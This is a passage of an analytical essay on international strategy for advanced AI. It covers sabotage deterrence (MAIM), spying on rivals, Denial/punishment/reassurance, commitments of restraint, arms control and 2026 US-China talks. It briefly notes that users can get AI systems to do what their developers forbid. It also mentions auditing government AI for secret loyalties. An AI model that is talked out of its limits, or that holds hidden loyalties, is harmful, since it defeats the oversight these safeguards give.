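MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a state that suffers a nuclear attack retaliates by destroying the attacker. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before anyone has attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, but it is preventive and raises the same legal problems as other preventive force. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain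 from a first strike, whereas MAIM works only if a first strike on an AI project would succeed.

The theory of preventive war gives MAIM some support. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of an attack can keep a rival from arming as long as the rival cannot arm in secret. Sabotage might also replace a much larger war, since B doesn't have to fight A's army if it can stop A's project by disabling a few buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable, for example by building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Unlike most other proposals, which try to make attacks harder, MAIM tries to prevent the shift in power by making a limited attack easier.

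Whether the threat deters A depends on what A would lose by trying. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in 2025 that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged by a rival. In the earlier illustration of secret arming, A needed at least a 20 percent chance of finishing to justify the cost, but an AI project can earn money before it is finished. If those earnings cover its costs, A loses nothing by trying, however good B's saboteurs are, unless they also destroy something else A values.

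Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. Threatening to sabotage a recursion in particular might also push the state towards less risky methods. Their answer is reasonable because slowing the shift can be enough to prevent a war.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

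MAIM requires each state to know roughly how advanced its rivals' AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that states would know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to follow, and there are many laboratories to watch.

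A state may lose its chance to respond if it misses a rival's breakthrough, and may start a needless conflict if it acts on a false alarm. Suppose that one rival project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognise nine in ten real bids but also raise an alarm over one in ten harmless projects. About two-thirds of their alarms will then be false, because harmless projects are far more common.

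Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would struggle to see each other's progress in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want to improve visibility through talks and verification, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to confirm where chips are. They are right that a frightened government might attack over a misread satellite image even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But MAIM would make sabotage a normal response to such evidence, which would give each side more reason to strike first.

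Spying may cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too. But theft helps the state that is behind. A comment defending MAIM, posted beneath a critical essay, suggests that stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is arguably sabotage because it narrows the gap. It may be the safest kind of sabotage, since it reduces the shift in power without destroying anything.

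The leading state has a strong reason to prevent this by hiding its work. A state might also hide powerful AI to keep it from terrorists, or because it feared an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore go too far when they think that a state which hardened its project and refused all transparency would give its rivals ample evidence of hostile intentions. Saddam Hussein's secrecy in 2003 did not mean that he had a nuclear programme.

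Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran also points to a danger for MAIM, since inspectors lost access to the sites bombed in 2025. If sabotage similarly drives an AI project into hiding, the attackers may delay it once and then be unable to monitor it.

### Deciding what calls for sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the essay that prompted the comment about theft, that a nuclear attack is unmistakable but AI progress is not. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, it is unclear which step China should refuse to accept. The rising side in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's account could also avoid war by gaining power in small steps.

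Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that in most projections it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. But a laboratory can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, so even if the recursion takes months, the laboratory's rivals may disagree about whether it has begun.

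They also argue that a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The grid may be safe for other reasons, such as fear of conventional retaliation. Vagueness is also easier when everyone recognises the act as hostile, because a country that attacks a power grid knows it is taking a risk. A company that improves its AI may think it is only doing business.

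If each state explained in talks which projects it feared and why, the other would be less likely to provoke it by accident. However, a state might exaggerate its fears to slow a competitor down.

### When sabotage fails or escalates

Even a correct decision to sabotage a project could turn out badly. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop an AI programme, since its owner could rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. A more destructive attack might start a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might consider an American lead in AI less dangerous than an attack to stop it.

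Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to disrupt because they need enormous data centres, rely on fragile supply chains and have lax security. They add that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack. A company that expects sabotage may hold back even if it can't tell from whom.

This reply fits badly with their aim of using early, limited sabotage to communicate growing discomfort and show that the saboteur is ready to go further. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it, or mistakes the attack for a technical fault, will not understand that message. At every step, a state would have to choose between secrecy, which is safer for it, and openness, which makes the message clearer to the victim.

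The RAND critics worry most that the threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals struck, it might be able to block their attacks. They say each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and they fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would face these pressures anyway, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. A known set of responses short of war could give such a country something else to try first.

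MAIM's best feature is that it offers an alternative to war. Its main weakness is that this alternative works only if A believes the threat, B sees the danger in time, and both agree afterwards that the sabotage was limited. A state could also reject the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of protecting AI projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation against saboteurs. This would make attacking more dangerous, but it would also signal to China that nothing short of a major war could stop the shift.

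### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to discourage an attack on AI projects into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed by defending, hiding or duplicating the targets. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Mueller also notes that denial works poorly against cheap attacks. If a cyberattack costs B 1 and stopping A's project is worth 100 to B, even a 5 percent chance of success makes the attack worthwhile, unless B fears retaliation.

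Punishment means threatening to retaliate for an attack. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably discourage large attacks, but a threat to use nuclear weapons over a small or deniable attack is hard to believe. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI industry may not deter an attack either, because a country losing the AI race might be glad to see both industries damaged.

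These approaches make attacking less attractive but leave B facing the same decline. Reassurance makes peace more attractive, which Mueller thinks could keep a state from a desperate war like Japan's in 1941. The United States might offer China joint research, shared technology or more openness about its plans, or it could deliberately leave its own AI industry vulnerable. He suggests that rewards work best if they continue only while both sides behave well. But if A pays B every year and can stop at any time, B still has to worry that A will stop once it no longer needs B's goodwill.

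A leading state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed as a reassurance. Protection might even create a new deadline, because if A announced that its projects would be safe from attack in three years, B would know how long it had to act. Mueller recommends starting with measures that do little to threaten anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks. He also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. That will be difficult because AI companies have good reason to make dramatic claims when seeking investors.

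### Surviving a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy combines denial with preparation in case the United States comes second. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and its aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes. Because it does not restrict AI progress, it does not require a rival's consent.

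A resilient industry makes an attack by a fearful rival less likely to succeed, while a military that can cope with the rival's new weapons reduces what the United States would lose by falling behind. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95, B would wait if military preparations kept its later chance of winning at 22 percent instead of 20. That assumes B gets the best terms A could offer. If A sets the terms after the shift, B needs a chance of about 46 percent, which would mean preventing most of the decline. A country that is far behind may also have little time or money to prepare.

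Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improved its intelligence gathering, kept up its own AI research, and prepared its society for cyberattacks and other dangers from AI. The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If he is right, resilience can keep pace with the shift in power, but if progress comes in a sudden leap, the promises will be worth little and the preparations may come too late.

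### Proving that a strong state will hold back

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it easy to do so. One difficulty they identify is that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Another is that the US government's aims may change, because new leaders take over or the present ones come to enjoy their power.

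An expensive signal does not necessarily reassure B. Suppose A would lose 30 from a war, and that dominating B would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 30 to convince B not to attack. The aggressive government would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then dominate B as well. B therefore can't conclude from an expensive signal that A is restrained. Patell and Guest find the same problem when A pays in instalments, as long as the payments don't depend on how A treats B.

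A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its promise is more useful. In the example, a penalty of at least 100 would make even an aggressive government keep its word, so B would not need to know which kind of government it faced. A penalty that large is hard to arrange. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country may not care what other countries think. The table lists the main ways Patell and Guest consider to make restraint believable.

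| Measure | Main cost to the leading state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Some loss of reputation if it breaks them | An aggressive state can make the same promises |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Fewer people to choose from | Officials change their minds or leave |
| Instructing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | Research to make the systems obey | Users may get round the instructions, or the state may rewrite them |
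| Hardware that prevents dangerous capabilities | Years of development and some lost benefits | Ordinary research may still lead to new weapons |
| More oversight of secret weapons and first strikes | Less secrecy and freedom of action | Brief or covert attacks may escape it |
| Valuable assets held by a third party | Loss of control over them | A dominant state may seize them or not miss them |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Limits on much of its arsenal | Somebody may deceive the sensors or build other weapons |
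| Automatic disabling of key assets after a first strike | Severe damage from a false alarm | New systems may lack the mechanism |

Rules on the use of force are among the more practical options. American presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking Congress first. Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to at least consult Congress before a first strike, but the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an attack by AI systems that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour.

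A country could face a larger penalty for attacking if it left assets with a third party. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It would lose little as long as it didn't attack. But the chips would have to remain valuable, and the host would have to notice an attack and destroy the chips before American forces could stop it. Few governments would accept such an arrangement today.

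The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Under it, a complaint about a serious breach could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This penalty applied only to Iran, so it could not stop the United States from leaving the agreement. A commitment by a leading AI power would instead have to bind the stronger party.

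The strongest commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination impossible. For example, an AI system might reliably refuse to design certain weapons. But users can still get AI systems to do things their developers forbid. A rival would also have to be sure that no other powerful system existed in secret, that nobody had altered the approved system, and that this system would not help build a less restrained successor. A guarantee that lasted through all later systems could be dangerous, because it might make mistakes in those systems impossible to correct.

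A promise of restraint can still prevent war if B only partly believes it. Suppose B would lose 100 if A dominated it and 20 in a war that was certain to prevent this. B will fight if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of domination. If B is sure that A will gain the power to dominate it, A must persuade B that the chance of A using that power is below 20 percent. But suppose B sees only a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such power and, if it can, a 60 percent chance that A will get it first. Then A only has to persuade B that the chance of A using the power, if A gets it, is below about 67 percent. Patell and Guest reasonably conclude that restraint is more practical while rivals are uncertain, and that it may need to last only until they catch up.

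This reasoning concerns the fear of losing everything. Even if A kept a promise not to threaten B's survival, A could still set the terms of trade or win over B's allies, and B may fight to prevent such losses.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

The leading state could also agree to limit its AI, which would directly reduce the shift in power. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think such treaties are unlikely to work because AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model may plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, so inspectors cannot tell its purpose from the outside. If they look inside, they may learn the owner's military and commercial secrets.

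Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem, because nuclear technology occupies a small and fairly separate part of the economy. A visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

They suggest making military uses of AI easier to recognise instead. Leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel with common standards, such as separate hardware and networks for military AI or technical markers in weapon systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. There is some precedent for policy creating such visible differences. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later put the missiles in underground silos to protect them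 from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, where they could carry larger payloads.

Vaynman and Volpe's plan could reveal hidden information about weapons, but it would do less to address a permanent shift in power. They assume that the leading countries will reach major milestones at about the same time and that no country will gain a long lead. If one country does, its rivals will fear its general-purpose AI, whether or not its weapons carry the right markers.

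Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful about verification, partly because they want to start with simpler facts, such as where chips are. Inspectors could count chips without reading anyone's algorithms, and a limit on chips might slow the largest projects. But counting chips would not reveal a discovery that let a country do more with the chips it had. It therefore seems more useful for slowing the shift in power than for proving that the shift has stopped.

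### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi called for talks on AI. When they met again in Washington in September, their governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The name is misleading because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the AI Dialogue. The two governments will use it to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs, and the channel was one of its few concrete results.

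If an AI system caused damage that looked like a deliberate attack, its owner could use the incident channel to explain before the other country retaliated. Each government might also use the dialogue to say which projects worried it. Either message would help with the problem of hidden information, but only if the other side believed it.

The announced terms commit the two countries to talk, but not to limit their AI, accept inspections or refrain from sabotage. They therefore neither slow a shift in power nor bind the country that gains from it. Regular meetings could still make stronger agreements possible by giving officials a place to negotiate limits or penalties. Patell and Guest add that repeated contact, unlike a single promise, can show whether a government's intentions are changing.

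### Counterparts inside a state

Officers who threaten a coup if the ruler automates the army are using a domestic version of MAIM, and it has similar weaknesses. The officers may not recognise the last moment when acting would still work, and their threat may persuade the ruler to hide the machines or remove them from their posts first. Engineers or soldiers can apply a milder form of the same pressure by going on strike.

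Divided control of AI systems is more promising, because it shrinks the ruler's gain in power. In the earlier example, a ruler falls if at least 30 percent of the security force's work stops. If machines do 75 percent of the work and he controls all of them, the people who do the rest cannot remove him by refusing to work. If the legislature can switch off a third of the machines, doing so while the people refuse to work would stop half of the work. The legislature would need physical control of the switch, since a legal right to use it would mean little if the ruler's guards held the building. Dividing control also resembles denial and resilience between states, because a plotter who seizes one system does not get them all.

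Rules requiring a legislature's approval before a leader uses force can bind him at home as well as abroad. AI systems that refuse unlawful orders are the domestic version of a foreclosure guarantee. Unlike a dictatorship, a democracy has an advantage over rival states here, because its courts and police may be able to enforce such limits while they are still independent.

Inspection should also be easier at home, because an auditor can examine a government's AI for secret loyalties without giving its design to a foreign enemy. Auditors who work for the ruler will not reassure anyone, so his opponents need inspectors of their own, or at least ones he can't dismiss.

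Reassurance within a country can include guarantees for people who leave office. A president who expects prison after losing an election has a strong reason to entrench himself, and an officer who expects a purge has a strong reason to plan a coup. Immunity, a pension or a safe place to live reduces what each stands to lose. But these guarantees may also let people escape punishment for serious crimes, which is very hard on the victims.

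These guarantees have the same problem as promises between states. Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990 but kept command of the army until March 1998, when he became a senator for life with legal immunity. British police arrested him in London that October at the request of a Spanish judge, and Chilean courts later removed his immunity. His army had protected him at home for eight years, but it could not protect him abroad, and its influence in Chile was fading. An officer who accepts a guarantee in return for letting machines replace his soldiers would have even less protection if the ruler broke it.
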